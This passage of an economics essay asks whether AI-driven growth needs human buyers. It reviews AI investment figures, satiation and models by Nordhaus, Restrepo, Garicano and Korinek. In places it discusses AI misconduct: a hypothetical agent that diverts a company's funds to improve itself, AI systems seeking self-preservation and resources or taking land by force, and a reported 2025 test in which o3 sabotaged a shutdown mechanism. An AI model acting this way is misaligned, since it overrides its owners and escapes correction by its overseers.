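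Some estimates are much higher. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, without subtracting imports. After subtracting imports, they estimated that technology contributed about a fifth of growth over the first nine months of the year.

Shares of growth can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a repost from an investment blog, breaks down growth in the third quarter of 2026. Consumption added 2.78 percentage points, fixed investment 2.10, inventory growth 1.64 and government purchases 0.97, while net exports subtracted 3.21. Consumption therefore accounts for 65 percent of growth and investment, including inventories, for 87 percent. Together these shares exceed 100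 percent because net exports reduced growth. A headline that gives only one of them makes that component look more important than it was.

Estimates also differ because the national accounts have no category for AI. ING economist James Knightley attributes 50 percent of growth in the year to mid-2026 to technology investment on a broad definition and 44 percent on a narrower one, without subtracting imports. Both definitions include software and computers that have nothing to do with AI. Changes in measured prices can also change the figures. The Rio Times reports that the latest upward revision to investment came mainly from new data on software prices.

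But subtracting imports can make GDP look lower than it is if statisticians subtract an imported chip without counting it as investment. Goldman Sachs thinks the accounts miss a good deal of investment in chips. It expects AI to add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027 with this investment included, but only 0.2 without it (*AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, 2026).

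The most careful estimates suggest that AI investment has directly added between zero and about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth rates since the start of 2025. Consumption usually added more. It contributed 2.5 points in the second quarter of 2026, when the US economy grew by 2.2 percent, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*. The AI boom is a weak test of whether investment can replace household spending, because that spending has mostly kept rising.

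Some of that consumption may depend on AI. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* reports that richer households have been doing most of the extra spending, after a rise in share prices made them wealthier. Wages can't explain the extra spending, because total wages rose only 0.6 percent after inflation over the past year, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Investors who expect large profits from AI can raise consumption by bidding up shares, long before those profits arrive.

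The same article argues that AI is also taking workers and equipment away from other projects. Construction excluding data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and some builders can't find enough workers. If a data centre takes electricians from a hospital that would otherwise have been built, the accounts show the data centre as a gain, but total investment may not have risen.

### The bill and the revenue

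Four companies account for much of the spending. Their combined capital spending was $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 93 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts. This was almost as much as the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives their spending plans for the whole year.

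| Company | Spent, January to September 2026 | Planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $132 billion | About $200 billion |
| Microsoft | About $106 billion | $175 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | About $150 billion |

The plans add up to about $745 billion, although some of this has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the company's property and equipment at the end of 2025.

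If everything the companies buy this year lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, it will have to earn nearly $200 billion a year after running costs. Next year's spending will need its own return. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate, before costs. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the same quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, and Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion, as Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports. But cloud revenue includes ordinary computing, and some of it comes from the AI developers, so adding it to their revenue would count some money twice.

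Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic about the return. They estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies charge $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, so a rack that is always in use pays for itself within a year. Even if the lower rent fell by 80 percent, the rack would pay for itself in four years. But these are advertised prices, and they will hold only as long as customers can afford them. Some of the largest customers are AI developers that pay partly with money from investors.

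### Circular financing

Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers, as Amazon is to Anthropic. Between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and received a claim on about 49 percent of its future profits, as Carpinelli and colleagues describe. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, so much of the money returned to Microsoft as payment for computing. When the companies renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

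Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the computing costs $6 billion to provide, the company has in effect bought a $10 billion stake for $6 billion. This may be a good deal, but the revenue is poor evidence that anybody else wants AI.

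The arrangement can still raise GDP. Buying a stake in a company doesn't count toward GDP, because it only changes who owns something. But Carpinelli and colleagues list the computing that a developer rents to train a new model as an example of investment, if the developer records it as research. That spending is then part of final demand, so the arrangement is a small working version of Tugan's loop.

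Suppliers have long financed their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. If a customer fails, the supplier can lose both the loan and the orders. This happened to the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel, which had lent billions of dollars to the telecommunications companies that overbuilt in the late 1990s, when many of these customers went bankrupt.

### What investors are betting on

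Meta's investment depends most directly on households. The company makes its money from advertising, largely by firms that sell to consumers, and it has no cloud business through which to rent out its computers. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in April that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

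Google, Microsoft and Amazon depend more on business customers, who already provide most of the leading AI developers' revenue. A firm can pay for AI out of what it saves on staff, even if its sales never grow. If workers receive 60 percent of American GDP, replacing work that accounts for 5 percent of their pay would free more than $900 billion a year, several times the return needed on this year's investment. Investors could therefore do well without any rise in household consumption. But if the spending claim proved right, the firms buying AI would lose sales and might not be able to pay for it.

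Investors who fund further AI development are betting that customers will come later, or that other investors will continue to expect them. These bets can sustain spending for years, but they make it sensitive to changes in investors' expectations.

If investors came to expect much less revenue, companies would cancel orders first. Halving the four companies' planned spending would remove about $370 billion, or 1.2 percent of American GDP. The direct loss of American output would be smaller, because much of the equipment is imported, which also limits how much the boom adds to growth. According to Tom's Hardware, computing components make up as much as three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and most of them come from overseas. If half of the cancelled spending would have gone on imports, American output would fall by about 0.6 percent of GDP, and foreign chip and server makers would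 lose the rest.

Falling share prices could do more damage. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that greater household wealth accounted for about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Shares in AI companies have recently fallen, and Brown reports that inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October, though one month is too little to show a connection. Debt would add to the damage. According to LaC News24, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, which they would owe even if the data centres stood empty. In such a slump, the collapse in investment would cause households to buy less.

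### Why an automated economy could differ

People did much of the work in all three economies, so even a government that cared mainly about industry had to feed and house its workers. Their consumption was partly an input to production, as in von Neumann's model, but production by machines would not require it.

It might also avoid the Soviet slowdown. In the formula above, each doubling of capital added less because labour stayed at 1. If machines could do everything workers do, building more of them would increase L as well as K. Doubling both would double output every time, as long as nothing else ran short.

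People also owned the capital, or controlled it through the state. Soviet planners wanted steel for tanks, Chinese officials wanted to meet growth targets, and the shareholders of American technology companies want profits they can spend or reinvest. These cases are evidence that human owners can keep an economy investing heavily for decades without giving households most of its output. We can infer little from them about what would happen if AI systems made those decisions.

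## Could people run out of things they want to buy?

Giving people money doesn't guarantee that they will spend it. Even if everyone received a share of the profits from AI, growth could stop because people already had all they wanted.

Economists call this satiation, and it is common with single goods. Few households would use more salt if it were free. Satiation with one good doesn't limit the growth of a whole economy, because people can spend their money on something else. But if they had enough of everything, extra output would be worth nothing to them. Growth could also slow before that point if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted but still wanted things that more machines would not provide, such as a teacher's attention or a house on a particular beach.

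### Keynes's forecast

In a 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. We feel absolute needs, such as food and warmth, whatever other people have. We feel relative needs only because meeting them puts us above other people. Keynes accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought rich countries could satisfy absolute needs within a century. He expected living standards to be four to eight times as high by 2030, and imagined people working 15 hours a week.

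Keynes was about right on living standards, since American output per person is now six or seven times what it was in 1930. But full-time employees still work around 40 hours a week. The American economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, saw no sign that people had had enough of either goods or leisure. Long hours are imperfect evidence that people still want more, because many can't choose their hours and many have gained much less than the average.

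Relative needs could keep people buying indefinitely, but growth can't satisfy them. If everyone wants to live on the best street in town, doubling everyone's income mainly raises house prices there.

### How spending changes with income

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel found that richer families spent a smaller share of their budgets on food than poorer ones. Much the same happens as countries get richer. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2 percent are now, according to the economist Alex Imas in *What will be scarce?*. Americans eat more than they did in 1900, but farm productivity grew much faster than their appetites. Workers and spending moved to manufacturing and later to services.

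Falling food prices explain part of this shift, because people could buy the same meals for less. Rising incomes also change what people want, even when prices stay the same. Imas cites a 2021 study by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attributed more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. He also reports that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

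This is good evidence that people reach a limit on particular goods but not on total spending. However, it covers only the incomes people have had so far. The richest households save a larger share of their income, as we would expect if wants ran out gradually, though some of them may be saving to gain status or to leave money to their children.

### Baumol's cost disease

Even if people always want more, growth may slow because some of the things they want are hard to produce more efficiently. The economist William Baumol described this problem in the 1960s, using live music as an example. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long now as it did in Beethoven's day. Car workers produce far more per hour than they used to, and their wages have risen as a result. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or fewer people would become musicians, so concert tickets become more expensive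 relative to cars.

Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University examined rising prices in American education and healthcare. It found many other explanations inadequate and turned to Baumol's.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argued that machines could take over more and more tasks without speeding up economic growth much, because growth may depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve. As automated goods become plentiful, their prices fall and people spend more of their money on everything else.

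How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, here a measure of how readily consumers replace one good with another. Suppose people start with one unit of machine-made goods (M) and one unit of human care (H), and give the two equal weight. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output, measured by what it is worth to consumers, follows the formula used earlier for Soviet capital and labour:

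Y = 2/(1/M + 1/H)

If M rises to 1,000 while H stays at 1, output rises from 1 to 2/1.001, or just under 2. If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(M × H), and output rises to about 32. If the elasticity is 2, the formula becomes Y = ((√M + √H)/2)², and output rises to 266.

| Elasticity | Total output after M rises 1,000 times | Share of spending on machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
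| 1 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 266 | 97% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the price of machine-made goods falls to a millionth of the price of care. People have a thousand times as many of these goods but spend almost nothing on them, so having even more is worth very little to them.

The table keeps the amount of care fixed, but workers no longer needed in factories could become carers. Suppose half the workforce starts in each sector, the elasticity is 0.5, and factory workers become 1,000 times as productive. Output is highest if only 3 percent of workers stay in the factories. It then rises to 3.8 times its original level, whereas it would only double if nobody moved. The United States gained in a similar way when people left its farms. But once nearly everyone works in care, few workers are left to move, and further gains in factory productivity add very little to output.

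In this example, the limit comes from both preferences and technology. People won't accept more gadgets in place of care, and nobody has found a way to provide more care per hour. If robots could provide care that people liked just as much, H would rise too and the limit would disappear.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus used the same reasoning to ask whether progress in computing would make the whole economy grow much faster. He defined an economic singularity as the point at which output grows by more than 20 percent a year, and looked for signs of it in American data.

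For his demand-side test, he examined whether consumers spend a larger or smaller share of their money on goods that become cheaper. If the share is larger, the fastest-improving goods gradually dominate consumption, and consumption growth speeds up. He used official price and spending data that began in 1929 and covered 89 categories, from housing to food.

Between 1929 and 2012, a category whose price fell by 10 percent relative to the average typically lost between 4 and 5 percent of its share of spending. In the two-good example, this would correspond to an elasticity of about 0.56. The estimate uses only the 48 categories with data for the whole period. The pattern was strongest between 1948 and 1969 and almost vanished over the next two decades. Between 1990 and 2013, categories that became relatively cheaper slightly gained share, although this could have been chance.

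Some information goods also went against the long-run pattern. Computers became about 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods, and their share of consumption rose from about 2.0 to 2.6 percent in the decade after 2000. Nordhaus shows that this fits an elasticity of 1.25. Photographic equipment became cheaper but lost share.

He concluded that shifts in spending had slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even an elasticity well above one could not cause a singularity from the demand side alone, because total consumption can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

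The supply side has no such ceiling. If computers can readily replace labour and other inputs in production, they make up a growing share of inputs. Since they also help to produce more computers, growth keeps accelerating. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years in Nordhaus's simulation, which assumes a constant number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and capital.

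| Supply-side sign | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Estimates close to one | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth much slower than at its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Capital grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
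| Rising share of information capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% of private capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computing | No general acceleration outside computing | Negative |

The last test is for improvements that official statistics might have missed. Businesses bought 77 percent of American information technology in 2002. If it had been improving much faster than the statistics showed, productivity should have surged in the industries that used it.

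At the pace Nordhaus observed, the two positive trends would take about a century or more to reach the levels he associated with a singularity. This is weak evidence about AI, because his data ended around 2015 and a new technology could break the trends.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the supply-side tests, keeping three of Nordhaus's six and adding others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. It rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity.

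The strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and research in business capital. These ratings are less impressive than they sound because the method compares recent values with a trend that stays flat after 2010. An indicator that was already rising can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise.

One of the neutral indicators comes close to measuring Tugan-Baranovsky's loop of machines making machines. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain. The figure would be 100 percent in a loop with no human labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that it is flat or slightly falling. The Lab doesn't repeat the demand-side test, so its results don't show whether consumers are spending more or less of their money on the things AI makes cheaper.

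### Work that growth can do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy where computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work.

Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Output can't rise without limit unless people or machines keep doing more of this work, or each unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level, without becoming extremely expensive, while output keeps growing. Restrepo suggests that energy, logistics and science may be bottlenecks, and that literature, hospitality and customer support are supplementary. He notes that the boundary depends partly on what people want in the future.

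Suppose only people maintained power lines while computing power expanded everywhere else. A shortage of maintenance would hold back the rest of the economy, so using computers for maintenance too would become increasingly worthwhile. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. If computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power, but its growth rate stays finite.

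People can still earn a living in this economy, but their pay can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose it takes five units of computing power to do one worker's job, and each unit adds $10,000 to output a year. The worker earns at most $50,000 a year. If 100,000 workers earn this much and there are a million units of computing power, workers receive a third of all income. If computing power increases to a billion units, output becomes 667 times as large. The workers still earn $50,000 each, but together they receive only 0.05 percent of all income.

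In Restrepo's model, the only lasting limit on growth is how fast computing power expands, which depends on technology. But the model excludes satiation by assumption, so it doesn't test whether people would want so much output. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that Restrepo's measure of output covers both how work produces goods and how much consumers benefit from them. He assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles this measure. That may be reasonable for factories, but it is false for consumers who are satiated or who want to have more than their neighbours.

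Thompson and colleagues also argue that growth may need less automation than Restrepo assumes. If some set of tasks is enough to raise output without limit, AI only has to do those tasks. Sport could stay entirely human, for example, without stopping growth elsewhere.

They doubt that computers could replace athletes at all, because spectators value human effort. Restrepo thinks enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch in most services. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI system offered the skill of a team of experts at any time of day.

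### Goods that need a person

Imas thinks many people would insist on a human for goods and services whose value depends on who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, live performance and handmade clothes. He expects people to spend more on these as they get richer. Some of them also meet Keynes's relative needs, because a tailor can make only so many suits, so not everyone can have one.

In an experiment by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that the experimenters would bar some others, chosen at random, from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. Imas also points to Starbucks,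 which has hired more baristas per store and reversed some of its automation after deciding that customers valued hospitality.

The experiments are good evidence that people value exclusivity, and that AI makes an object seem less exclusive. They are weaker evidence about what people would do with a vastly larger income. Imas notes that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, but machines have not yet been able to do most of that work, so the figure doesn't show that customers prefer a human.

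The economist Philip Trammell objected to this in a comment on the essay. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and by his estimate people have become hundreds of times richer since then. Yet performers still receive almost none of our spending. He thinks this is because inventors have kept producing new things to buy that don't depend on a human provider. If he is right, comparing today's rich and poor is a bad way to predict what everyone will buy in a richer future.

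Imas had offered a different explanation in the essay, arguing that craftsmen lost out to factories because most households were too poor to turn down a much cheaper shirt or chair. He expects spending to move back towards human work once basic goods are cheap enough. Neither explanation implies that wants will run out, so the disagreement is mostly about who will meet future wants.

In an earlier essay, Imas described how demand could collapse if owners of capital already had everything they wanted and displaced workers had no money. He now argues that owners will keep spending because a desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy, and that some of that money will pay people to work.

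Such spending could prevent a slump without adding much to growth. If owners spend ten times as much on piano lessons but the number of teachers and their hours don't change, the price of a lesson rises tenfold. The teachers are richer, but they give no more lessons than before. Output is limited in this case because customers prefer human teachers and human time is scarce.

### When computing outruns the problems

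AI could also run short of work while people still had wants it could meet. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes how this might happen, building on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which production consists of solving problems.

Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it attempts. Each attempt is then worth $80 on average. If there are a million problems and only enough computing power to attempt half of them, computing power is scarce and its owners can charge $80 per attempt. If computing power grows enough to attempt two million problems, half of it is idle. Competition then drives its price to zero, and whoever controls access to the problems receives the $80 per attempt.

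The effect on workers depends on whether AI can work alone. If it can, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. If every problem still needs a person, human time becomes the scarce resource and workers receive all the income. Garicano gives radiology as an example. AI has beaten radiologists on some benchmarks since 2017, but hospitals still need a person to handle unusual cases and take responsibility, and radiologists' pay is at a record high.

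The glut of computing occurs because the number of problems is fixed. Garicano also considers what happens when firms can create new problems by turning a vague need into a task with clear instructions, suitable data and a way to check the result. If preparing a task costs $30, firms keep doing it until all the computing power is in use, and computing earns $80 − $30 = $50 per attempt. If preparing a task costs $90, no firm does it and the glut remains.

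This limit comes from technology and law, since rules about data and liability affect the cost of preparing a task. It doesn't depend on preferences, because a solved problem is worth $100 however many others AI has already solved. The glut can return if we add satiation to the model, so that a solved problem becomes less valuable as people get more of what they want. Once its value falls to $37.50, an attempt is worth 0.8 × $37.50 = $30, which just covers the cost of preparing the task. If the value falls further, firms stop creating tasks and additional computing power has no use.

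### Output that people do not value

Once people had everything they wanted to buy, additional computers would be useless only if their purpose were to serve consumers. The robot economy started with 1,000 robots, and people took 200 tonnes of steel a year. Suppose they will never want more than that. The robots already make more than enough, so another robot adds nothing that consumers value. In Kantorovich's terms, that robot's shadow price is zero if the goal is to serve consumers.

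Yet after 20 years of reinvestment there are nearly 20,000 robots, and output has grown almost twentyfold in tonnes but not at all in its value to consumers. The limit comes from how we value output, and it doesn't stop anyone from building robots. Their owner might build more to gain power, or an AI system might do so for its own purposes. Either way, GDP would keep rising, because it counts new robots as investment.

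The cost disease need not stop robots from multiplying either. In the two-good example, machine-made goods increased a thousandfold, but the value of output to consumers little more than doubled because human care was in short supply. Steelworks don't use human care, so robots could still multiply a thousandfold.

Machine-building would slow down if it had a bottleneck of its own. Suppose the law required a person to inspect every new robot, and there were only enough inspectors to approve 500 a year. If 5 percent of robots wore out each year, there could never be more than 10,000 of them, however much steel they produced.

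## Could AI systems have demand of their own?

Software already makes purchases. Some AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, can order shoes, rent a server or pay another AI system for help. The final buyer would still be human if such purchases served people, but growth could continue without any human buyer if they served only the AI system.

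### Three kinds of machine purchase

Suppose a father asks an AI agent to buy school shoes for his daughter, and it pays $60 for a pair. The agent chooses the shoes, but the purchase is still household consumption, as it would be if he had sent a neighbour to the shop.

The agent also used some electricity and a little chip time. These needs are derived demand, because someone pays for them to get the agent's work. If parents stopped using shopping agents, orders for chips would fall.

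Autonomous AI demand is spending by an AI system, from funds it controls, for ends that are not those of a human owner or client. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 a month by translating documents, then spends $600 on computing and $400 on telescope time to catalogue asteroids. The observatory has a paying customer, but no person gave the system this goal or wants the catalogue. Only purchases of this kind have no human end buyer.

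To have demand of its own, an AI system would need control of funds, discretion over how to spend them, and goals that don't reduce to its owner's. A system that tried to acquire asteroids but had no money would add nothing to demand. A printer that reorders ink when it runs low can trigger a payment, but it has no discretion over the spending. A trading program may have discretion over billions of dollars, but it invests them to make money for the fund's clients. A useful test is whether the system's spending would change if its owner's wishes changed.

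Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a company gives an agent $1,000 for a research task, and the agent spends $300 of it to improve its own abilities, against the company's wishes. The agent doesn't own the money, but controls it until somebody notices. It resembles an employee who books first-class flights at the firm's expense. An AI system that manages a dead donor's trust is the reverse case, because it still serves a person's ends even though nobody alive can change its instructions.

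Even agents that buy only for people can change what an economy produces. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call such agents proxy consumers and point out that they will sometimes buy the wrong thing, because people can't specify their preferences completely. If half of all agents buy slightly too much tea and the other half slightly too much coffee, some people get the wrong drink, but total demand for each is about right. If most agents run on the same model and it leads them to buy too much tea, the errors don't cancel out. The price of tea rises, and farmers plant more of it than people want.

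This weakens the steering claim even if AI systems have no demand of their own, because people's money then steers production imperfectly. Hadfield and Koh, however, cite a model in which agents' mistakes lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

### Does AI have any reason to buy?

The argument that people will remain the only end buyers has two premises. An economy has no reason to produce things that nobody wants, and AI used as a tool wants nothing, not even to keep running. An economy of such tools would do nothing unless people asked it to. On this view, people could automate nearly every job and still be the only source of demand. Some who accept this argument add that growth would stall unless governments gave people money to spend, perhaps through a basic income.

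Defenders of the argument can accept that AI could have motives of its own, and that such AI would end the dependence on human buyers. They can make the same exception for a tool that kept filling orders after everyone who wanted the goods had gone. The disagreement is about what counts as a motive and whether AI will have one.

Critics reply that the pursuit of power is a sufficient motive for growth. Even a group that feeds few people can use every extra machine if it is competing for control of land, energy and weapons. This is a strong objection to the idea that growth needs a mass of consumers. But if the competitors are people who use AI as a tool, the end buyers are still human, as they are when a general orders tanks. The end buyers would not be human only if the AI systems themselves were pursuing power.

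One argument that AI systems would have demand of their own starts from a claim by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which Korinek (2019) cites in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*. Omohundro and Bostrom claim that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources whatever its final goal, because these things help with almost any goal. This makes it more plausible that an AI system with an odd or modest goal would become a large buyer. But the claim assumes that the system has a final goal, which people who argue that AI systems are tools deny.

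People who think growth depends on human buyers also argue that an economy serving only itself would be a bubble and would burst. This is true when investors expect customers to repay them, as in the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. The argument less clearly applies to AI systems that wanted more machines for their own ends, since they wouldn't need anyone to repay them. Tugan-Baranovsky's loop of machines making machines was fragile because each firm relied on the others to keep buying. A buyer with its own use for the machines would make the loop less fragile.

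### From films to rockets

Human demand may have no special role in the economy. When a country's population grows, the newcomers both work and buy, so production and demand rise together. If the newcomers were instead AI systems that could do the same work and liked the same films, cars and phones, it is hard to see why the economy would react differently.

Real AI systems are unlikely to want cars, so the next step in the argument replaces them with ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building quantum computers. People already spend money this way. Jeff Bezos used some of his Amazon fortune to build rockets at his company Blue Origin. If everyone with spare money spent it on rockets instead of films, workers and factories would shift from making films to making rockets, and the economy would keep running. AI systems with money and projects could therefore support demand as people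 do, even if the projects were useless to people.

One reply is that final consumption depends on the buyer's intention, not on the type of good. Jeff Bezos's rockets can count as consumption if he pays for them himself and expects no return. But if every listed company announced that it would spend all its money on rockets, share prices would collapse because shareholders had expected profits. On this view, the thought experiment only works if AI systems have spending preferences independent of their owners'. Otherwise their earnings belong to people, and ordinary economics already describes how people use that income.

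The thought experiment takes for granted that an AI system controls funds and has goals of its own, and the reply is right that this is the assumption that matters. The stock market example is weaker evidence that demand must be human. Share prices would fall because the companies had broken their promises to investors, even though the rocket makers would have more orders than ever. An AI system without investors would have no such promises to break.

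Evidence is mixed on whether AI systems have goals of this kind. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which language models made choices consistent with maximising a stable measure of value, but they also cite work that questions whether the models' preferences are stable. They report that o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism during a 2025 test. That is evidence that a model can act against its instructions, but lasting demand would need a goal that persists across tasks. These studies are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

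### What the accounts would record

The national accounts can't settle the dispute, because they classify purchases partly by the buyer's legal status. Where slavery was legal, the food a slaveholder bought for enslaved workers was in economic terms an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. Suppose a farm sold $100 of bread to households and bought $30 of food for its enslaved workers from a neighbouring farm. Together, the two farms would add $100 to GDP. If the law then reclassified the workers as employees, and the farm paid them $30 that they spent on the same food, the two farms would add $130 to GDP while producing the same goods as before.

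The example describes only how emancipation changed the accounts, and emancipation gave people far more than that. The same accounting change could happen with AI. If a company's AI system uses $30 of electricity to produce a $100 service for a household, GDP is $100. If the law made the system an independent seller and treated its electricity as consumption, GDP would be $130, even though the system used no more electricity than before.

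If the change were more than paperwork, it would give the worker or the AI system real choices. Free workers can refuse the job, save their wages or buy something other than food. An AI system that controlled its earnings could likewise stop buying electricity for its old task and buy telescope time instead. To find out whether AI has demand of its own, we would have to look at who decides what the machines make and what people receive, because GDP could be consistent with either answer.

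### Korinek's model

The economist Anton Korinek describes people and machines in the same terms, which avoids the question of what AI wants. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), he notes that economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects of investment. In his model, both supply work and use resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, but he sees the economic function as the same.

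Each group grows when it gets more than it needs to maintain itself and shrinks when it gets less. Korinek takes this from Malthus, who thought that population would grow until most people had only enough to live on. Output also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In his simplest example,

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

where Y is output, T is the fixed resource, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity. The share of output that goes to whoever owns the fixed resource is α. Strictly, Lₕ and Lₘ measure capacity for work, so a rise in Lₕ could mean more people or more capable ones.

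Suppose α is one half, T is 100, a person's productivity is 1, and each person or machine needs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units. Because land is limited, one more worker would add only half a unit, which is less than that worker needs.

If a machine is only as productive as a person, it also adds half a unit and needs one. The land supports 100 people and machines in total, so every machine takes the place of a person. More generally, machines can increase the number of people only if

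(1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

where sₘ and sₕ are what a machine and a person need. In this example, a machine has to be more than twice as productive as a person. If it is six times as productive, the first machine adds three units and uses one, which leaves two for people.

Korinek calls the set of possible long-run combinations the absorption frontier. For machines six times as productive as people, it includes these points:

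| Machines | People | Output per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 180 | 300 |
| 300 | 141 | 441 |
| 450 | 77 | 527 |
| 600 | 0 | 600 |

Up to 120 machines, people and machines benefit each other. Beyond that, they compete for the land's output, and people lose out even though total output keeps rising. In the last row, no people remain, and the economy produces six times as much as it did with people alone. Korinek concludes that machines can produce solely for machines, and rejects the idea that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods" as a fallacy.

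Who owns the land determines which row the economy ends up in. With 120 machines, each machine produces just enough for its own upkeep. The 180 people produce only 30 units by working, a sixth of what they need, and get the other 150 as rent on the land. Korinek points out that this case could describe an economy where people own everything, including the machines, or one where the machines are free but own nothing. The machines absorb the same resources whether they are tools or independent buyers with no wealth.

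Machines can consume more than they need to keep running only if they acquire some of the land. They would own about 43 percent of it in the row with 300 machines, and all of it in the last row. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, suggests that they could acquire it lawfully, for instance by saving more patiently than people, or take it by trickery or force.

If machines keep becoming more productive, people in the model eventually disappear unless one of three conditions holds. People might keep the whole fixed resource, so that machines never receive more than their upkeep. AI systems might have no use for the resources used to make people's food and other goods. Or AI systems might need something that only human work can provide. Korinek suggests policies such as guaranteeing everyone enough to live on and reserving some property for people.

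The model is good evidence that production doesn't logically require human buyers. It doesn't show that such an economy would avoid slumps, because it assumes that people and machines together always absorb everything they produce. Keynes's objection to Say applies here too, since an AI system that hoarded money would leave goods unsold, just as a cautious household does. The model also treats goals and growth as interchangeable. A data centre that absorbs electricity for its shareholders isn't an independent buyer, although Korinek correctly notes that absorbing resources doesn't require consciousness.

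The same difficulty affects his attempt to find machine absorption in real data. In his 2019 lecture, Korinek divided American GDP for the second quarter of 2018 into human absorption (consumption, 68 percent) and machine absorption (investment, 18 percent), with government spending shared between them. He thought this greatly understated the machines' share, because firms record most of what AI uses as intermediate spending. But the figures show only roughly where resources went, not whose ends they served. Investment includes new houses, which people live in, and most of the machines were making things that people would buy.

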